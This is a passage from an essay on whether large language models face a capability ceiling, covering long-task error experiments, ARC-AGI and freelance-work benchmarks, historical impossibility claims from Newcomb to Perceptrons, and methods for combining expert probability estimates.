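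*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693, and 99.99% allows 6,931. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point across that whole range, and would make it look as if progress had stalled.

Their experiment separates carrying out a plan from making one. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many common words. It then receives words one after another and must keep a running total of their numbers. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

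The reason was that accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no more resistant. This contradicts LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate, and a rising rate is worse for LLMs. But reasoning models did not have the problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. A sceptic who said that no amount of scaling would fix this weakness might well have been right, but that would hardly have mattered, because a change in training fixed it.

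Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. DeepSeek-V3, without a chain of thought, could not get past six. These sums are easier than most long tasks because a model can add up the parts in any order.

Even a sudden collapse need not mean that a model has reached the edge of its reasoning ability. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, and found that LeCun's formula fits the results badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the text and cause a wrong answer once their total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their model, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

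1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²)),

where *r* measures the noise. If a model succeeds half the time at length 100, this formula gives 94% at length 50 and 16% at length 200. LeCun's formula would give 71% and 25%. So accuracy stays high for a while and then drops steeply, which on a graph looks much like Apple's collapse. The fit was very good on most tasks, though it failed completely on one. A good fit doesn't prove that the mechanism is right, but it does show that steadily accumulating noise is enough to produce a cliff.

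The most direct answer to Apple came in November 2025. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special reasoning training. Their method goes as follows:

1. Start a fresh call to the model for every move, and show it only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position.
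2. Discard any answer that is very long or in the wrong format, since such answers are wrong more often.
3. Keep asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. Make that move, and pass the new position to the next call.

If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, this kind of vote picks the right one with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), where *k* is the required lead. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks do not need many more votes per step.

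This result comes close to refuting the compounding-error argument as a claim about what LLMs can ever do. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Errors were also not perfectly independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and discarding suspicious answers helped mainly because it removed mistakes that several tries shared.

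On the checkers puzzle, however, shared mistakes limited a similar method that Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested in *LEAD*, again with the strategy in the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, so voting could not correct them. The method failed beyond 11 checkers a side, which takes only 143 moves to solve. Pushkin and Abbé reached 13 a side by having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, because a wrong move often leads to a contradiction soon afterwards. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that the difficulty is specific to each model and that one model could catch another's errors.

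These experiments make a fixed limit on task length hard to defend. How long a task an LLM can complete depends on whether someone can divide it into steps, whether anything catches the errors, and whether the checker tends to miss the same errors as the LLM. All of these conditions are easy to meet for puzzles, but nobody knows how to meet them for a research project.

### Earlier predictions, as of late 2026

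Marcus's 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" is the most famous prediction of a limit, and one of the hardest to score, because "hitting a wall" specifies no test or date. As a forecast that progress would soon stall, it was wrong. It looks better as a claim that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, since today's agents write and run programs, and mathematicians use proof checkers to verify what AI produces. But that is a claim about how AI will improve, so it gives planners no reason to expect that AI will stop improving.

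Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles problems unlike anything it has seen, which many sceptics consider the main weakness of LLMs. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, gives a best score of 24% among the 1,455 teams that entered that year's competition. A year later, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported a winning score of 91.25%, with four teams above the organisers' 85% threshold for the grand prize. Faisal attributes the result to symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt to each puzzle during the test, so Marcus and Chollet can claim some of the credit for their side.

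Models beat the third test, ARC-AGI-3, faster. It puts an agent into a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that people could solve every game. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that all four leading models tested scored below 1%. The scoring is strict. It squares the ratio of the actions a person needs to the actions a model takes, so a model that takes twice as many gets about a quarter of the credit. But strict scoring does not fully explain these results. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. A common failure was that a model recognised what an action had done but could not turn this into a general rule about the game. This is very close to LeCun's complaint that LLMs lack world models.

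By September the complaint no longer applied. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a different setup. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person. It wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as compact logical statements in its own shorthand. ARC Prize describes these as symbolic world models. LeCun might not accept them as world models, but they worked in these games.

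The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes entirely from the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The other setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already found in July that the same two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). On one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the changes. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was also about how the test setup affects scores. A low score can reflect the testers' limits on memory and tools, and an attacker will not keep to those limits.

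Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, partly because developers optimise for them. ARC-AGI-3 saturated in about six months. A perfect score does not amount to AGI, as ARC Prize itself says, because the games are bounded and deterministic while the world is open-ended (quoted in R&D World). The lesson for planners is that a score of 0.43% in May 2026, on a test where human players could pass every game, looked like strong evidence of a missing ability but was almost worthless as a forecast for September.

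The third prediction is that developers will run out of text. Sarma and colleagues cite a window of 2026 to 2032, which has only just opened, so the prediction may still prove correct. But less depends on it now because, as Sinha and colleagues note, developers can train models on rewards alone, without human demonstrations. This works best where results can be checked automatically, so a shortage of text might slow progress in some kinds of work and barely affect others.

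### Proofs, freelance projects and research

The strongest recent results are in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did so badly on simple games under the official setup, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is better evidence that AI can carry out an enormous plan than that it can invent one. Either way, the result is very hard to reconcile with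 the idea that errors must overwhelm long chains of reasoning, because a proof checker catches the errors.

Mathematics is unusual in having such a checker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work. It gives them real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's new model, about twice the score of the other models in its table. People judge these projects, so training against an automatic check does not fully explain the rise. The best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects.

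The research group Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This blind spot makes voting fail, and a model that cannot tell that its own report is worse than a human's will not improve it by checking it again.

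Epoch's headline makes the models look worse than their grades do. Measured against the staff standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. A pass mark that high makes a near miss look the same as a complete failure. The results also come from one organisation at one point in time, so they cannot show whether the gap is closing.

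Sceptics would expect AI to succeed mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer, because developers can train on the check and agents can retry until they pass it. They would expect originality and judgement to keep lagging even as computing power grows. Epoch's findings fit this well. Optimists would expect every kind of work to improve, with open-ended work some way behind because it is harder to train for. Epoch's findings fit this too, and the Remote Labor Index fits the optimists' view better, since a true ceiling on open-ended work should have prevented a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. The evidence of 2026 therefore counts against the view that current systems were already close to their limit, but it does much less to settle whether that limit is below general intelligence.

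If models kept improving at proofs and programs for another year or two while their research remained below Epoch's standard, that would distinguish the two views and be real evidence for a ceiling. Such a ceiling would give limited comfort, because even sceptics would expect AI to keep getting better at checkable tasks. These include cyberattacks, since an attacker can find out at once whether a break-in has worked.

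## Confident impossibility claims in the history of science and technology

Experts have often argued from accepted science that nobody could build a certain machine, and some of the most famous of these arguments failed within a few years. That record is only weak evidence that claims about AI's limits will fail too, because people retell the failures and forget the claims that held. It is more informative to look at how the arguments went wrong: most of the reasoning was sound, but it applied only to the designs known at the time.

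### Newcomb and the flying machine

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb published "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight eight weeks later. The flight's full importance was still unclear the following March, when the engineer Octave Chanute (1904) surveyed the state of aeronautics.

Newcomb's main argument, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, relied on the square-cube law. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. A machine small enough to fit in a watch case might carry a button across a room, but every enlargement would make it worse at carrying its own weight. Newcomb doubted that a machine of any size could lift a person. He also saw no way to land, since only speed holds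 the machine up and a pilot who slowed down would fall.

The law is true, and it applies to airliners. But lift depends on speed as well as wing area, roughly as the area times the square of the speed, so a copy twice the size can fly if it goes about 41% faster. Newcomb explained in the same essay that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. The difficulty is power, because the larger copy weighs eight times as much and must move 1.41 times as fast, which takes about eleven times the power. Newcomb expected its engine to deliver less than eight times as much. So the law allows large flying machines if their engines give more power for their weight. Newcomb considered steam and electricity, while the Wrights used a petrol engine, a type already used in cars.

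Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law compared only machines "on the same model throughout". Yet he also wrote that no possible combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine, and that the demonstration was as complete as it could be. That conclusion went beyond his argument, which covered only enlarged copies of one machine. He thought success would take "a great discovery, not a great invention", but an invention was enough. Landing was also easier than he supposed, because an aircraft can touch the ground while it is still moving.

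### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the remark from *The Times* and defends it. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which his colleagues fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried. But nuclei repel the positively charged protons, so nearly all of them missed, and the beam used far more energy than the hits released.

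This was a good objection to proton beams, but newspapers turned it into a much broader claim. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported, under the heading "A theory exploded", that experiments had proved hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. Rutherford may have encouraged this reading. According to another account of the speech, he said that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

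Rutherford may not have believed his own public dismissal of nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release this energy and played down the idea to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace. This fear does not prove that he disguised his views, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring what experts believe from what they say in public.

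Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, read about the speech in London and thought of a way round the objection. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight. About 80 doublings would be enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's reasoning depended on the experimenter supplying the energy for every particle, but in a chain reaction the experimenter supplies only the first few neutrons and the material supplies the rest.

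Szilard had trouble interesting anyone in this. In March 1934 he wrote to Hugo Hirst of Britain's General Electric Company that physicists had "conclusive arguments" against creating new sources of energy at present, but that they might "miss the point". That summer the company's laboratory rejected a more modest proposal of his, for making radioactive material for medical use. Szilard replied that its estimate of the efficiency was wrong by a factor of at least ten million, but the laboratory did not change its decision.

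The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks that a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the whole scheme in the patent that Szilard applied for that year. On his blog Restricted Data, he explains that it relied on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons stuck together, and that Szilard had no evidence that any element would behave as he needed. One of the proposed reactions would have absorbed energy. By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up on the scheme too, and he wrote to the British Admiralty that day to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

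That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei split in two when they absorb neutrons. Szilard heard about this fission in January 1939, saw that it might supply the neutrons he had been looking for, and reinstated the patent. Finding a reaction to which Rutherford's objection did not apply had taken a little over five years, and building a reactor that ran on it took four more. Szilard had been wrong about nearly every detail, but as Wellerstein says, he did not have to catch up when fission was discovered, because he had already thought through what such a reaction would mean.

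### Fermi's caution and Szilard's

In January 1939, nobody knew whether fission released neutrons. Leo Szilard thought it must, because the fragments would be too heavy for their charge. He was afraid that Germany would build a bomb, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. According to Szilard's "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that a one-in-ten chance was hardly remote "if it means that we may die of it".

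Rabi did not dispute the number, so his disagreement with Fermi did not come from a lack of evidence about neutrons. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

Both habits make sense, but they suit different jobs. A scientist who reports a discovery should claim no more than the evidence supports, because other scientists will build on the claim. Someone who is deciding whether to prepare for a danger has to consider what happens if the danger is real, and by the time the evidence is strong enough to publish, it may be too late to prepare. Fermi applied the standard for reporting a discovery to a decision about whether to prepare, though in his defence he also set up an experiment to find out. The story also comes from Szilard, who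 told it many years later, knowing how things had turned out.

The question about neutrons cost little to settle. Szilard needed a gram of radium for the experiment. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one and rented the radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. The wealthy friends had asked the wrong question, since the uncertainty was the reason to do the experiment.

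The result still left open whether a chain reaction was possible. If each fission releases *ν* neutrons on average, and each neutron has a probability *p* of causing another fission, the reaction keeps going only if

*νp* ≥ 1.

The Columbia group estimated *ν*, the average number of neutrons released per fission, at about two, so at least half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. The true value is about 2.5, which lowers the requirement to 40%. Nobody knew whether a real mass of uranium could meet that requirement, because other materials absorb neutrons and some neutrons escape. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the American government's official account of the bomb project, describes the physicists as still far from an answer in the summer of 1940. For a year and a half, they had to make decisions about secrecy and money without knowing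 whether the danger was real.

### The dispute over secrecy

Szilard wanted physicists in America, Britain and France to keep their results from Germany. On 2 February 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses the letters and telegrams to reconstruct what happened next. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed everyone had dropped the idea. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons, just as Fermi was reluctantly agreeing to hold back the Columbia papers.

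The plan nearly worked even after that. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised to support it. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but went along with the attempt. Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his team needed to publish first to get funding for nuclear power. He and his colleagues could also hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

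Mistakes about what was already public did much to undermine the proposal to withhold results. The French cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because they had read that a group in Washington had already announced the result. That group had seen a different, harmless effect. At Columbia, the head of the physics department, George Pegram, decided in favour of publication after Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the work. Szilard says he had told this physicist, a friend, in confidence, so there had been no leak.

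On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research programmes followed. The paper may also have helped start the Soviet programme.

Joliot's team did not expect an atomic bomb for many years, if ever. Weart says they were entirely correct about the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. But a bomb needs either plutonium or enough of the rare isotope uranium-235. Plutonium was still undiscovered, and nobody had seriously considered separating that much uranium-235. Less than six years after Rutherford's speech, some of the world's best nuclear physicists were again reassured by the limits of one design.

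Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The figure determined whether graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. When Szilard suggested keeping it secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram came to agree with Szilard and Fermi complied. German physicists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. They used deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

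MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace, gives a less favourable assessment. It concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Both judgements can be right, since a precaution may be well worth taking given what people know at the time and still turn out to have changed little.

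### What early preparation cost and bought

The early preparations were cheap. After the $2,000 for radium, the American government provided $6,000, mainly for graphite, and then gave Columbia a $40,000 contract in November 1940. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $2 billion, roughly forty thousand times these sums combined.

Even small sums for chain reaction research took far too long to arrive. Albert Einstein signed Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and a government committee met in October. The Army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The $6,000 did not arrive until the following spring. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States did a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.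 In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved a group of scientific advisers on the day it met. He worried that Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars and a chain reaction proved impossible, and some of the advisers were recent immigrants. Work stopped for another six months.

In *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) reviews a report on how little influence these scientists had over the bomb and draws the lesson that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with. Szilard would probably have agreed, since he described his own circle as "green". The letter to Roosevelt may also have achieved less than people think. MIRI says the letter led to the committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Borrowing a gram of radium and leaving a few numbers unpublished seem to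 have been more worthwhile.

Preparation also had a downside besides its expense. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about Szilard and the later missile race, argues that American scientists rushed to build a bomb because they thought they were racing Germany, which had decided against a comparable project in 1942. On this account, a precaution against a German weapon helped create an American one. This is a serious objection to the crash programme but a much weaker one to the cheap experiments and the secrecy, which would have made sense even without a race.

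### *Perceptrons*

The most relevant precedent for today's dispute comes from AI itself. The perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, in its simplest form multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot do some simple tasks. The usual example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to satisfy

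*w*₁ > *t*,  *w*₂ > *t*,  *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*  and  0 ≤ *t*.

The first two conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is more than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, the sum is also more than *t*. This contradicts the third condition, so no suitable weights exist for training to find.

Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that deeper networks could do more, and they had no theorem ruling them out. Their intuitive judgement was that the extension would be "sterile", and they said this judgement needed research. The main difficulty was training, because when a deep network gives a wrong answer, it is hard to know which of its many weights to change. Back-propagation, which works this out by going backwards from the output one layer at a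 time, became widely known in 1986, 17 years after the book.

Many people nevertheless took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, which Daily Papert reprints. In it, one of two sisters builds her models out of computer programs and wants the Defense Department's research money for herself, so Minsky and Papert set out to kill the other, like the huntsman in *Snow White*. It is hard to say how much the book contributed to the decline of neural networks, because simple networks were already disappointing people and the rival camp benefited from the belief that the book had ruled out neural networks altogether.

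A funder who read the theorems carefully in 1969 would have known that they did not cover deeper networks, but also that nobody could train one well. That was a fair reason to spend less on neural networks, but not to stop looking for a training method. The theorems about transformers that answer in one pass need to be read with similar care, but in their case a workaround, chain of thought, is already in use.

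### Limits that held

Inventors have been proposing perpetual motion machines for centuries, and none has worked. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining them in 1775. Some would produce energy from nothing, and others would run forever on the heat of their surroundings. An argument that goes back to Sadi Carnot in 1824 shows why better engineering does not help with the second kind:

1. Take an ideal reversible engine, which turns heat into work as it flows from something hot to something cold, and which can also run backwards as a refrigerator.
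2. Suppose that some other engine, working between the same two temperatures, is more efficient.
3. Use that engine to drive the reversible one backwards.
4. Together, the two would move heat from cold to hot with no outside help, which nobody has ever seen happen.

The argument does not depend on how the supposedly better engine works, so it applies to engines nobody has thought of yet. It rests on a law of nature that could in principle be wrong, but an inventor would have to overturn that law, and a clever new design would not be enough.

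Claude Shannon's theorem of 1948 about communication is equally general. For a channel with the standard kind of random noise, the highest rate at which anyone can send data with as few errors as they like is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second,

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The proof covers every possible code. With 3,100 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, the limit is about 31,000 bits per second, which is close to what modems achieved over ordinary telephone connections in the mid-1990s.

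A few years later, people were getting millions of bits per second through the same copper wires. Shannon's theorem was still true. The narrow range of frequencies came from equipment in the telephone network, and broadband engineers used a much wider range that the wire could carry. Someone who had applied the theorem to the narrow range and called the result the wire's limit would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

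Newcomb wondered whether flight would be like the ancient geometry problems of squaring the circle and trisecting an angle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. Those proofs still hold, but they cover only constructions with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and putting two marks on the ruler makes it possible to trisect an angle.

This suggests testing a new impossibility claim by asking whether the argument depends on how the machine works. Carnot's argument does not, but Newcomb's depended on keeping the same design, and Rutherford's on firing charged particles one at a time. If an argument depends on the design, a different design may get past it, though we can't tell from the argument when anyone will find one. Most claims about a ceiling on AI depend on the design, since they concern next-word prediction or a fixed number of layers.

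### Promises that failed

Confident predictions of progress have a poor record too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a human can. More than sixty years later, the best AI agents still fall short on over half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but no power station runs on fusion yet.

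Bhabha had an excellent reason to think that fusion power was possible, since the sun runs on fusion. Birds were similar evidence for flight, and human brains are similar evidence for AGI. But an example in nature doesn't show when engineers will be able to copy it, and it may not even show that they can. Newcomb pointed out that a flying machine, unlike a bird, has to carry a pilot as well as itself.

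The two kinds of failure can occur together. A known design may be unable to do a job, as skeptics claim, and the job may still get done, but decades later than optimists promised. If both happen with AI, the result is the replacement world with a long and unpredictable delay.

### Why the famous cases give no base rate

People usually retell failed impossibility claims to support a cause. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website named after a supposed perpetual motion wheel, retells Newcomb's mistake. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaigners, who warn about advanced AI, retells Fermi's "Nuts!" and Rabi's reply. The first cause is hopeless and the second may well be right, but people can cite past expert errors in support of either, so those errors are not much help in telling them apart.

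Retellings also simplify the stories. Szilard's idea supposedly came to him as he waited at a traffic light, but the BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story twice with slightly different details. Popular versions seldom mention the hypothetical particles in his patent, or that he gave up just before he heard about fission.

Even if every story about a failed impossibility claim were accurate, nobody could work out from them how often such claims fail. Ten failures would be a 1% failure rate if experts had made 1,000 confident impossibility claims, but 50% if they had made only 20. Nobody knows the total, because there is little to write about when an expert correctly says that a machine will not work. Lists of failed promises have the same problem, since few people remember a forecast that came true on time.

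Even if we knew how many impossibility claims had been made, we could not calculate a failure rate without deciding what counts as a failure. Rutherford, for example, was right that proton beams were an inefficient way to produce energy but wrong to dismiss atomic energy altogether. Some claims also take a long time to fail. Minsky and Papert's judgement about deeper networks would still have looked correct in 1980. A rate that averaged claims about aeroplanes and perpetual motion machines would also be a poor guide to LLMs, because the arguments against those two machines differed so much in strength.

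Researchers could better estimate how often impossibility claims fail by choosing the claims before checking how they turned out. They might take every article in one engineering journal over a decade that called some technology impossible, define in advance what would count as a failure, and check whether each claim has failed since. They should also record whether each argument covered every possible machine or only a known design. The famous cases, which are not a representative sample, suggest that arguments about a known design fail much more often.

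## How to turn expert disagreement into probabilities

Nobody knows how often impossibility claims fail, but a planner setting a budget still needs some idea of how likely a dangerous ability is. An expert who says "1%" usually means 1% if their own argument is right, so a planner who starts from even the most convincing expert's number also has to allow for that argument being wrong.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

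Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to do this, which they apply to fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. For a claim about AI, "sound" has to include that the argument applies to the systems people actually run, with their tools and memory. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

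where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true.

Suppose an argument for a ceiling leaves a 1% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability within ten years. The planner gives the argument an 80% chance of being sound, and would put the chance of the ability at 40% if it is not. The total is

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008 + 0.08 = 8.8%.

This is almost nine times the expert's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the argument to cut its own estimate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total only to 8.1%. Raising the chance that the argument is sound from 80% to 95% would lower the total to about 3%, so a sceptic who wants to reassure planners should work on showing that the argument applies to real systems.

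A second argument for the ceiling would also help, if it could be right even when the original is wrong. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being right, both would be wrong only 4% of the time, and the total would be about 2.6%. But two theorems about transformers that answer in one pass are not independent, because chain of thought gets around both.

The 40% is the hardest number to defend. It is roughly the probability the planner would have given if nobody had made the argument, so it has to come from other evidence, such as trends and forecasts.

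### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets report error rates of around 88%.

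Most of these rates are too low to matter much here. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total in the example would be 1.04% instead of 8.8%. A 20% chance of failure is reasonable only if the main worry is that the argument is correct but describes the wrong system. Ord and colleagues separate these possibilities by asking whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If the chances of a yes were 95%, 86% and 98%, their product would be about 80%. For the theorems about transformers, the calculations are mostly correct and the model is the weak point, so 80% is generous.

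Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, shows how badly a model can fail even when the theory is good. The designers at Los Alamos were some of the best physicists in the world and knew the work was dangerous, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that added greatly to the yield. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Someone who ignores an LLM's tools when estimating what it can do is making a similar mistake.

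Long arguments are also more likely to contain errors. One safety analysis of an American particle collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the risk it reported. Two researchers did find a gap in the reasoning, after the collider had been running for five years. When they fixed it, their new estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in an argument does not mean its conclusion is false.

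### The same discount for optimists

The formula also applies to arguments that progress will continue. Suppose someone extrapolates current trends and gets a 95% chance of the dangerous ability within ten years. If the extrapolation has a 70% chance of being sound, and the chance of the ability is 20% if it is unsound, the overall chance is about 73%.

A planner who has heard both arguments should put them in one sum, because they cannot both be sound. With a 30% chance that the ceiling argument is right, a 40% chance that the extrapolation is right, and a 30% chance that neither is (in which case the planner guesses 30%), the total is

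0.3 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 47%.

These inputs are invented, but writing them down forces the planner to say how much of the total rests on each argument.

Optimistic arguments can also be partly right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's scenario with what happened in 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff they describe would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A planner who treated the scenario as simply wrong would discard a forecast that is off by a year or two.

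### Combining experts who disagree

A planner often has the experts' probabilities but no good way to judge their arguments. If one expert gives the dangerous ability a 2% chance and another gives it 60%, the simple average is 31%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 2% is odds of 0.0204 and 60% is odds of 1.5. Multiplying the two odds gives 0.0306, and the square root of that is 0.175. Converting back to a probability gives 0.175 / 1.175, or about 15%.

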